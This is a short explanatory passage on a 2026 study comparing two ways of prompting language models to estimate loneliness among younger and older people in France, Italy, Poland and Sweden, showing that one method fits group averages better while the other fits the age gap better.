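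A method of questioning models can improve their estimates of group averages but worsen their estimates of the gap between groups. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) compared two methods of asking models how lonely younger and older people are in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. For France, DeepSeek's estimates under one method missed the two groups' averages by a mean of 0.69 points but the gap between them by only 0.06, because the errors for the two groups were similar and mostly canceled out. However, few of the answers behind these estimates were valid. Under the other method, the estimates missed the averages by a mean of only 0.31 points but the gap by 0.62, because they were almost exactly right for older people and wrong for younger people. The better method depends on whether the researcher wants to know how lonely people are or how much loneliness differs with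 age, and finding this out required survey data from real Europeans.
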